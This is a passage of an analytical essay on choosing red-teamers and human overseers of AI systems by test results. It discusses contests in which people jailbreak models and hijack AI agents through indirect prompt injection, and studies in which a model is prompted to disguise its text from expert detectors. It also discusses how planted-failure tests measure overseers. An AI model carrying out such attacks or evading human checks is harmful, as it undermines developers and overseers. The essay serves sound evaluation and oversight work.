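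When the remaining bots have similar scores, cost and reliability can decide between them. Developers' accounts of their methods are less useful. After the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that harness design mattered most once everybody used leading models. In the spring survey, four of 33 features were statistically significant, but none remained so after correction for the number of tests. If the budget allows, buying the median forecast of a few good bots is safer than relying on the top bot alone, especially if the bots use different models.

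When the developer changes the model after the purchase, the buyer should run the old and new versions side by side on fresh questions before switching. If the gap between them varies from question to question as much as the gap between the bot and professional teams did in spring, about 100 questions would be enough to detect a drop of 5 points. Until those questions resolve, the old version's record is only a starting estimate of the new one's performance.

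## Choosing red-teamers from competition results

A red-teamer tests an AI model by trying to make it fail, for example by getting it to reveal private data or break a rule its developer set. AI companies and governments recruit red-teamers from public competitions. Most of the leaderboards count successes, which increase with the hours someone puts in as well as with ability, so the top-ranked entrants may not be the most skilled.

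### The main competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, a website where people win prizes by making anonymised AI models misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. The first contest was small, with 631 people making 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000, by Gray Swan's count.

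The UK AI Security Institute sponsored a much larger contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents, with about 62,000 successes. The organisers released 44 tasks in four weekly waves. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people won prizes, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the institute.

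A later contest tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents through the material the agents read while working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times.

Smaller weekly challenges have run since June 2025. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest, its largest prize pool so far (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Other companies also run contests, including one by the security firm CrowdStrike that offered $100,000 and ended in September 2026.

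### What the leaderboards count

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful had about 88% of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, each made about 4,800 attempts and had about 150 successes, while the other 414 averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. In that case, both groups succeeded in about 3.2% of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, but the figures could equally reflect a few participants who made many more attempts. The leaders may also have chosen harder targets, in which case their success rate would understate their skill.

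Some models are much harder to attack than others. In the 2025 contest, attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time on the most robust model and 6.5% on the least robust. In November 2026 the range was 0.3% to 11.4%, so an entrant who happened to choose the easiest model could expect 38 times as many successes as one who spent the same effort on the hardest. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to seek out the weak ones, but entrants can soon tell which model is easier to attack.

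Success counts also hit a ceiling. The top five in the 2025 contest all finished with 924 successes, counting each task once per model, which is exactly 44 tasks times 21 models. The contest had 22 models, two of which joined late, so the five had probably succeeded at everything that counted, and speed decided their order. The same thing happened in a ten-day contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box, two security companies, ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 registrants solved at least one of the 11 tasks. The median active player solved ten, and 72 solved all 11. About 98% of active players solved the easiest task and 34% the hardest, so the hardest task provided nearly all the information about who was best.

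Speed is a poor way to separate top performers, because it depends on when they were free. Bozdemir and colleagues found that the median time to a first solution was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only 19 minutes from when a player opened a task. Bonuses for being first have the same weakness and favour people in convenient time zones.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest had several leaderboards, with prizes for total successes, for speed and for being first to succeed against a particular model. The person who won the most money, $9,262, ranked fourth by total successes. The person ranked tenth by total successes won more money than the one ranked fifth. A recruiter would therefore have made a different shortlist by using prize money instead of total successes.

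Luck affects the results because entrants see the model's response before they ask for a judgement and can try repeatedly, then submit the run that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attempts on the same models, many failed, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

A count of successes can also include the same idea many times. In the same contest, one person had 63 nearly identical successes across 21 tasks and nine models. The idea behind them was valuable, but they were closer to one discovery than to 63.

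### How a busier entrant beats a better one

Suppose Priya is better than Tom at every target. She succeeds on 12% of attempts against an easy model and 2% against a hard one, while his rates are 8% and 1%. Priya has a job and spends most of her limited time on the hard model, while Tom has a free month and spends most of it on the easy one.

| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the easy model | 100 | 1,800 |
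| Successes on the easy model | 12 | 144 |
| Attempts on the hard model | 300 | 200 |
| Successes on the hard model | 6 | 2 |
| Total successes | 18 | 146 |
| Successes per attempt, all targets together | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Average of the two models' success rates | 7.0% | 4.5% |

Tom has far more total successes than Priya. He also has more successes per attempt, because most of his attempts were on the easy model. Priya ranks higher only when the organiser calculates each person's success rate separately for each model and weights the models equally. The fix is therefore to compare success rates on common targets rather than overall success rates.

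Counting each target only once, as Gray Swan's main ranking does, reduces the advantage of making more attempts but does not remove it. If 40 targets are equally hard, a skilled entrant who succeeds on 3% of attempts and tries each target 30 times will beat about 24 of them. A weaker entrant who succeeds on 2% of attempts but tries each target 100 times will beat about 35.

A competitor's success rate has to count every attempt, including those never submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 67,634 submitted attempts. About 13% of these succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Someone who submits only what has already worked could have a perfect rate per submission. People can also practise elsewhere and bring in a finished method, so even a full log misses some effort.

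Telling a 3% success rate from a 2% one also takes a lot of data, about 3,800 attempts from each person for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The busiest entrants in Gray Swan's contest made that many, but the typical entrant made far fewer. The number needed is higher in practice because successive attempts are often small variations on one idea, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

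Scoring by rate discourages the exploratory attempts that turn up new weaknesses. Scoring by volume makes sense if the aim is to collect as many failures as possible, which is what sponsors pay for. An organiser who wants to compare people can instead give everyone the same budget. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, rotates entrants through the models in 25-minute sessions and ranks entrants by the number of tasks they complete. Equal time with each model makes a simple count much fairer, but the short sessions will favour quick workers over patient ones.

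### Whether the same people lead again

There is little published evidence on whether the same people lead from contest to contest. The papers on Gray Swan's contests mainly compare models and treat the entrants as a single group. The 2025 top ten would be a natural group to follow, but a sound comparison with later leaderboards would require knowing who entered again, how much they tried and which targets they attacked.

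A running total cannot show whether top performers stay on top from one round to the next. In its weekly challenges, Gray Swan gives ten points for each success, rewards people for taking part week after week and adds up the points in a global leaderboard. If everyone were equally good and equally active, weekly scores would be pure luck. The totals after ten and twenty weeks would still correlate at about 0.71, because the second total includes the first, while scores from the two separate ten-week periods would not correlate at all. Player ratings and bug-bounty records, which track payments to outsiders who report security flaws, have the same problem wherever they add up a whole career.

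Persistence can now be tested properly, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six editions of the hijacking contest between late 2025 and August 2026. By the earlier calculation, about 47 returning entrants would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 between success rates in two editions. The test should use rates on common targets, because a correlation between counts of successes might only show that the same people had more free time in both editions.

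Recruiters already act as if past results predict future ones. By June 2025 Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from its competition entrants. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) studied teams in capture-the-flag contests, where competitors solve security puzzles, and found that teams judged recruits mainly by their earlier results. This shows only what the teams believed. People who join strong teams also get better results partly because of their teammates, so their later results don't reflect their own skill alone.

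There is better evidence that entrants differ in some lasting way. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied another capture-the-flag contest and found that people who reported more expertise in both AI and such contests generally scored highest. Of those who reported neither, 85% completed at most one task. Of those who knew AI well but had little contest expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Expertise lasts from one contest to the next, so some persistence seems likely. But these results mostly separate novices from everyone else, and a recruiter choosing among the top fifty needs finer distinctions.

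### Why an advantage may not last

Success in red-teaming can make later success harder, as in Berk and Green's account of mutual funds. Gray Swan gives the sponsoring labs the attacks on their own models, and the labs can train the next version to resist them.

Dziemian and colleagues provide a rough measure of how fast this happens. They ran the same 2,679 successful attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate fell by well over half, from 45% on the older model to 16% on the newer one. Some of the attacks were originally found against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which inflates its figure, but even if all of those worked again, the rest succeeded about 37% of the time.

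Patching takes the old methods away from everybody, so it does not by itself change the ranking. But it hurts people whose results depended on one method and favours those who keep finding new ones. A single contest can't distinguish the two groups. Rules on sharing have a similar effect. In the weekly challenges, entrants must keep their methods private until 30 days after an event ends, after which rivals can copy them.

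Successes against the most robust models may better predict an entrant's future performance. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target in that contest, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the successes against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An entrant who beats a hard target has probably found a more general weakness, so a scoring rule could reasonably give such successes more weight.

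The job has also changed. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever entrants could usually defeat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says models are now much more robust, testing AI agents takes considerably more technical knowledge, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. The leader of a 2024 contest could therefore have kept all their skill and still fallen behind.

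### Building a varied group

A company that hires red-teamers to find a model's flaws wants them to find as many different flaws as possible between them. Suppose the best red-teamer finds 60 flaws. The second-best finds 55, but the best also found 50 of those. A third finds only 30, but the best missed 20 of them. Hiring the best two reveals 65 flaws, while hiring the best and the third reveals 80.

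If the top five on the 2025 leaderboard all succeeded at every target that counted, any one of them covered as many of those targets as all five together. They may have used quite different methods, but the ranking doesn't record them.

In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues grouped similar successful attacks and found five families that worked on at least three different tasks. Four different people each produced one of these families alone, and nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that if the organisers had invited only one of those four people, they would probably have missed the other three families or found them later.

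A weak member can lower a forecasting team's average, but a red-teamer's failed attempts waste only time and money, so it is less risky to recruit unusual people as red-teamers. Microsoft has set up an alliance of outside red-teamers that draws on universities and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks. Unusual recruits still need a minimum of competence, as the results of the capture-the-flag novices suggest.

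A recruiter could use a public contest to make a shortlist with a low bar for entry, then test everyone on it against the same new targets with the same limit on attempts. The recruiter would first hire the person with the best results, then keep adding whoever found the most flaws that the people already chosen had missed. Repeating each successful attack several times would keep a single lucky run from counting.

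### AI systems as red-teamers

In 2025 Anthropic entered its AI model Claude in seven cybersecurity contests, most of them designed for people. The results varied so much that someone could have found one to support almost any opinion of Claude.

| Contest | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| Collegiate cyber defence, qualifier (February) | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, for high-school students (March) | 297th of 10,460 teams |
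| Hack The Box, AI against humans (March) | 30th of 161 teams, 4th of 8 AI teams |
| Collegiate cyber defence, regional (March) | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF (April) | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb's invitational (June) | 39th of about 180 teams |

The Airbnb contest alone supports opposite conclusions about Claude's skill. After an hour, Claude had solved 13 of the 30 challenges and stood in 4th place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Anthropic writes that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of seven contests.

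Most of this variation comes from the difficulty of the contests. Claude solved easy challenges very quickly and got stuck on hard ones, so it did well in a contest for teenagers and badly in contests that attract the world's best teams. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's score of zero there does not show that it was below the median.

Accidents and tools also affected Claude's results. In the Hack The Box contest, a researcher who was moving house started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that starting on time would have put it 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. In the first defence contest, the researchers mistakenly gave Claude an outdated tool, and the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams. In PicoCTF, it progressed much faster once it could use standard security software. Each result therefore applies to Claude with a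 particular set of tools and operators on one occasion.

Contests between machines have the same problem. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a final in which AI systems worked on software vulnerabilities for almost 143 hours without human help. The scoring discouraged volume by scaling each team's total by the accuracy of its submissions. Yet *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the final, attributes most of the gap in scores to system stability. The winner scored 392.8 and the runner-up 219.4, after two of the early challengers stalled partway through, probably because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Reliability matters in a product, but the ranking would have misled a buyer who read it as a measure of skill at finding flaws.

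Current leaderboards also rank systems whose scores are too close to separate them reliably. On BB Arena, a small independent benchmark, the three best systems had solved 22, 21 and 21 of 100 tasks by 25 November 2026. Chance alone would change a score of 22 by about four tasks from one set of 100 to another. The system that solved the most tasks on its first attempt was not the overall leader, so the winner depends on whether extra attempts count.

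Any record from 2025 is now out of date. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. A buyer choosing an AI red-teamer can follow the same procedure as for automated forecasters, with fresh targets instead of unresolved questions and an equal number of attempts for every candidate.

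## Choosing human overseers

An overseer checks an AI system's output or actions and can reject or stop them. Unlike red-teamers, who go looking for failures, overseers have to notice failures among output that is mostly fine. Whether a test can pick out people who are good at this depends on the task, because stable differences between people are large in some kinds of checking and almost absent in others.

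### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is bad output that the overseer approves, and a false alarm is good output that the overseer rejects. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. If one output in a hundred is bad, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no bad output. The miss rate alone is also a poor measure, because an overseer who rejects everything has no misses.

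Suppose Ana catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones, while Ben catches 90% and wrongly rejects 2%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad. Ana stops 95 of them and Ben stops 90, but Ana rejects 3,996 good outputs and Ben rejects 1,998. Ana is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 400 false alarms. That may be true for an agent that can move money, but it is probably false for one that drafts emails. An organisation has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss before it can rank overseers.

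People who judge whether others are lying often believe lies and often doubt the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They caught 47% of the lies and called 39% of the true statements lies. A judge who distrusts everybody will catch far more than 47% of lies without being any better at telling them from truths.

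### The lie-detection wizards

Lie detection is also the closest precedent for choosing overseers by test. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman gave thousands of people successive tests of whether they could tell which videotaped speakers were lying. Average scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A few people scored 80% or more on at least two of three tests, and in 2004 O'Sullivan and Ekman reported 29 such people, whom they called "wizards". The number later reached 50.

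Bond and Uysal (2007) replied in *On Lie Detection “Wizards”* that chance could explain the results. If each test has ten statements, a guesser has a 5.5% chance (56/1,024) of getting eight or more right on one test, and a 0.86% chance of doing so on at least two of three tests. So 10,000 guessers would produce about 86 wizards, and 10,000 people with the ordinary accuracy of 54% would produce about 223. A stricter rule requires at least nine out of ten on the first test and at least eight on one or both of the others. About 34 of 10,000 ordinary judges would still pass, so about 8,500 would produce 29 wizards.

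The calculation shows that luck could explain the wizards' scores, but it doesn't show that the wizards lacked skill. O'Sullivan and Ekman tested thousands of college students and found no wizards among them, which is hard to explain by luck. Even under the stricter rule, luck alone should have produced about ten wizards among 3,000 students of ordinary accuracy. This argument works only if the students had the same chance to take the later tests as everybody else.

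An earlier paper, *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, also reported high accuracy in three professional groups, two from law enforcement and one of clinical psychologists with a special interest in deception. A group's high average is less likely to be due to luck than one person's high score, but researchers who test many groups will eventually find one that did well by luck.

Testing all 29 wizards once more, on ten new statements, would have come close to settling whether they were skilled or lucky. About 24 of them would score eight or more if they were right 85% of the time, but only two or three would if they were lucky people of ordinary accuracy.

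The closest thing to such a retest involves just two people. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. (This is a different Bond from the critic of the wizards.) Two correctional officers scored over 80%, then 90% in a second assessment, with no bias towards calling people liars. Even if the second assessment had only ten statements, a guesser would do that well about once in 90 tries, and two guessers would both do so about once in 8,700. This is decent evidence that the two officers were skilled. But their job was dealing with offenders, so they may have been experts on people like those in the videos, and the result is little evidence of how well they would judge a politician or a chatbot.

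*The reliability of lie detection performance* (2008) retested university students a week apart. Their performance was highly reliable when they judged children's yes-or-no answers, but when they judged adults telling true or invented stories, their scores from the two sessions were not significantly correlated. Further experiments tested whether the type of liar, the type of interview or the way the lies were set up explained the difference, and none did. The students did poorly on every task, so even a consistent top scorer might not have been good enough to hire.

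In 2008, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo followed their 2006 pooled analysis with another, on how much people differ. After removing measurement error, they found that people's ability to catch lies had a standard deviation of under one percentage point. People differed more in how willing they were to believe others. On a test with 20 statements, luck has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the test's reliability would be at most 1² / (1² + 11²), or 0.008. Reaching 0.8 would take about 10,000 statements per person. If the estimate is right, screening the general public for people who are good at catching lies is impractical, and any real experts are too rare to affect the average.

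### People who can recognise AI-written text

Tests of who can spot AI-written text appear to give similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 people recognised AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, and training raised accuracy on other texts only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, and another in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from experts' advice.

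Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group who could tell AI text from human text. They paid freelancers to read 60 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half generated by a language model from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used such models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. Someone guessing would get 54 or more of the 60 right about once in 20 billion tries, so luck doesn't explain this reader's score, even though it was the best of five.

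Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people for their similar backgrounds, before seeing any scores from them. All four did well on the same articles. This is much better evidence of skill than a search for top scorers, because choosing people by background doesn't favor those who scored well by luck. Together the five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles, with 3.3% false alarms. Confidence would have been a poor way to find them, since the experts rated theirs at 4.4 out of 5 and the four unreliable readers rated theirs at 4.0.

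The five experts judged four more sets of 60 articles. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each expert caught, followed by the percentage of human articles each wrongly flagged. "Disguised" means the researchers told the model how to avoid the clues the experts had listed.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
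| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 |
| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |

After three rounds, readers 3 and 5 had each caught 84 of 90 AI articles and raised two false alarms. Over the next two rounds, reader 5 caught 56 of 60 and reader 3 caught only five. The drop was too large to be luck. Reader 3 had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro, which wrote the AI articles in those two rounds, used plenty of both. The readers got no feedback on their accuracy, so reader 3 had no way of knowing that it had fallen.

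The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even with reader 3 on the panel. Reader 1 looked for names that models tend to invent, reader 4 looked at how the article flowed, and reader 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded natural. A panel whose members use different clues therefore gives some protection if a new model fools one of them. However, the study had only five expert readers, and the models it tested them on date from 2024.

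Agreement between ordinary judges remains moderate. For *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), annotators judged whether Hindi texts were written by a person or a model. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The same annotators reached 0.72 when judging whether a text was fluent. If an organisation uses one such reader per item, its results will depend partly on which reader each item gets.

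### Face recognition

The best-documented differences between people are in recognising faces. *The Oxford Face Matching Test* reports test-retest correlations of 0.67, 0.77 and 0.75 for three standard tests, taken twice by about 70 people. These are as high as the best year-to-year correlation for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, and the tests take minutes instead of a season.

Police forces have tried to use this persistence to choose staff who are good at recognising faces. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, screened about 1,600 Australian police staff with three online tests and invited those whose average score was at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm, a level that fewer than 5% of people reach. Thirty-eight came to the laboratory weeks later for ten new tests. All but two did better than the average student in the comparison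 group, and 24 were still above the 1.7 mark on face matching. But, as usually happens on retesting, some dropped back, and 12 fell below the mark on both matching and memory.

Stricter selection gave a larger lead over the students in the follow-up. The 11 of the 38 who had passed the mark on every screening test, not just on average, led by 1.68 standard deviations for memory and 2.07 for matching, against 1.23 and 1.68 for the full 38. Dunn, Summersby and colleagues (2020), in *UNSW Face Test*, recommend the same two steps: giving a large crowd a cheap test, then giving those who pass a careful one.

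Super-recognisers' skill has limits: they were no better than students at remembering which scene they had seen a face in (64% against 63%). But Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 super-recognisers were better than 381 other people at spotting AI-generated faces, a task much closer to an overseer's job.

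Laboratory tests also miss some skilled people. In Berlin, *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) compared laboratory tests with a test built from real police images. Of the 270 officers who finished everything, the 68 whom the laboratory tests had identified as super-recognisers did better as a group on all five parts of the police test. But some officers who had failed the laboratory criteria also excelled at it. (Ramon advises the Berlin police and helped to design their test.) The wrong answers in the police test are faces that a recognition program had mistaken for the target, so the test favours people who can catch the program's mistakes, as a useful overseer must.

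### Why some checking skills are stable

Faces and AI-written articles contain usable clues. Two photographs of the same person share features that a good observer can compare. Russell and colleagues' experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and both clues were present in the text. A liar's manner seems to offer much less, so there may be little room for skill in detecting lies from it.

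Feedback also matters. People who use a language model every day see thousands of texts they know it wrote, which trains them even if researchers don't. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), participants who were told immediately whether each answer was right became more accurate. Few people ever find out which strangers have deceived them. Correctional officers may be an exception, because they can check a story against a file.

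Reading medical images falls somewhere in between. The clues are in the picture, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may not learn of it for years, if ever. In 1996 Craig Beam and colleagues showed the same mammograms to 108 American radiologists, and the share of cancers each radiologist found varied by at least 40 percentage points. Part of that gap is luck, because it compares the best and worst of 108 people, so it is weaker evidence of lasting differences than the face retests.

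Some oversight tasks, such as checking whether a program passes its tests or whether a summary matches the document, offer clues and a correct answer to learn from. Using the tone of a model's account of its own actions to judge whether the account is honest looks much more like lie detection, and a test meant to select people who are good at it may well pick them at random.

### Tests with planted failures

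A direct way to choose overseers is to hide known failures among good outputs and count what each candidate catches. The earlier formula for comparing two contestants, applied to percentages, gives

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two people's true rates and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. For a 95% catcher and a 90% catcher, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 planted failures each.

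| True rates to tell apart | Items needed per person |
|---|---|
| Catching 95% or 85% of failures | 137 planted failures |
| Catching 95% or 90% | 431 planted failures |
| Catching 98% or 95% | 585 planted failures |
| Wrongly rejecting 2% or 4% of good outputs | 1,137 good outputs |

Russell and colleagues paid $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, which implies four to eight minutes per article. At that speed, each candidate would need 57 to 115 hours to complete a test with 430 planted failures and 430 good outputs. The test can be shorter if both candidates judge the same items and tend to miss the same failures. In the best case, where the weaker candidate misses every failure the stronger one misses and some others, about 150 planted failures are enough.

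Even a test with 60 planted failures can make a candidate look better than they are. If 100 candidates all have a true catch rate of 90%, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will catch 59 or 60. An organisation that hired that person would expect a catch rate of about 98% or more but get 90%.

As with forecasters, choosing a good group is easier than naming the best person. If candidates' true catch rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, testing each candidate on 60 planted failures gives a reliability of about 0.63, and testing on 140 gives 0.8. The two-stage selection suggested for bots works here too, with about 60 planted failures for every candidate and a fresh set for the top third.

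The good outputs in the test need as much care as the bad ones. If a supposedly good output has a flaw that the organisers missed, the best candidate will catch it and be marked as raising a false alarm.

### When real failures are rare

Waiting for real failures is not a practical way to test an overseer's skill. If one output in 1,000 is bad and an overseer checks 100 a day, the overseer would need about 17 working years to encounter 430 real failures, and nobody would know about the ones the overseer missed.

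People also miss more failures when failures are rare. In a 2013 experiment, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12%. A selection test in which half the items are failures measures something closer to the 12%. Candidates also know they are being watched, and they have to concentrate for an afternoon instead of a year.

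The remedy is to keep testing overseers after hiring by planting occasional failures in their real work. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. This is slow. If one output in 100 is a planted failure, an overseer who checks 100 a day needs 430 working days, or about 20 months, to build a record that distinguishes a 95% catch rate from a 90% one. By then the AI system will have changed several times. Planting more failures would speed this up, but failures would no longer be rare, and everyone's scores would again be too high.

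Pooling the overseers' results partly solves this problem. Ten overseers together see 430 planted failures in 43 working days, enough to estimate the team's average catch rate to within about three percentage points. A manager could then notice that attention is slipping, but not which overseers are responsible.

A change of model warrants a separate test, because one person's accuracy can suddenly collapse, and a collapse takes far fewer items to detect than a five-point gap. Thirty articles from o1-pro were enough to show that reader 3 had stopped catching AI text, though ten would probably have sufficed.
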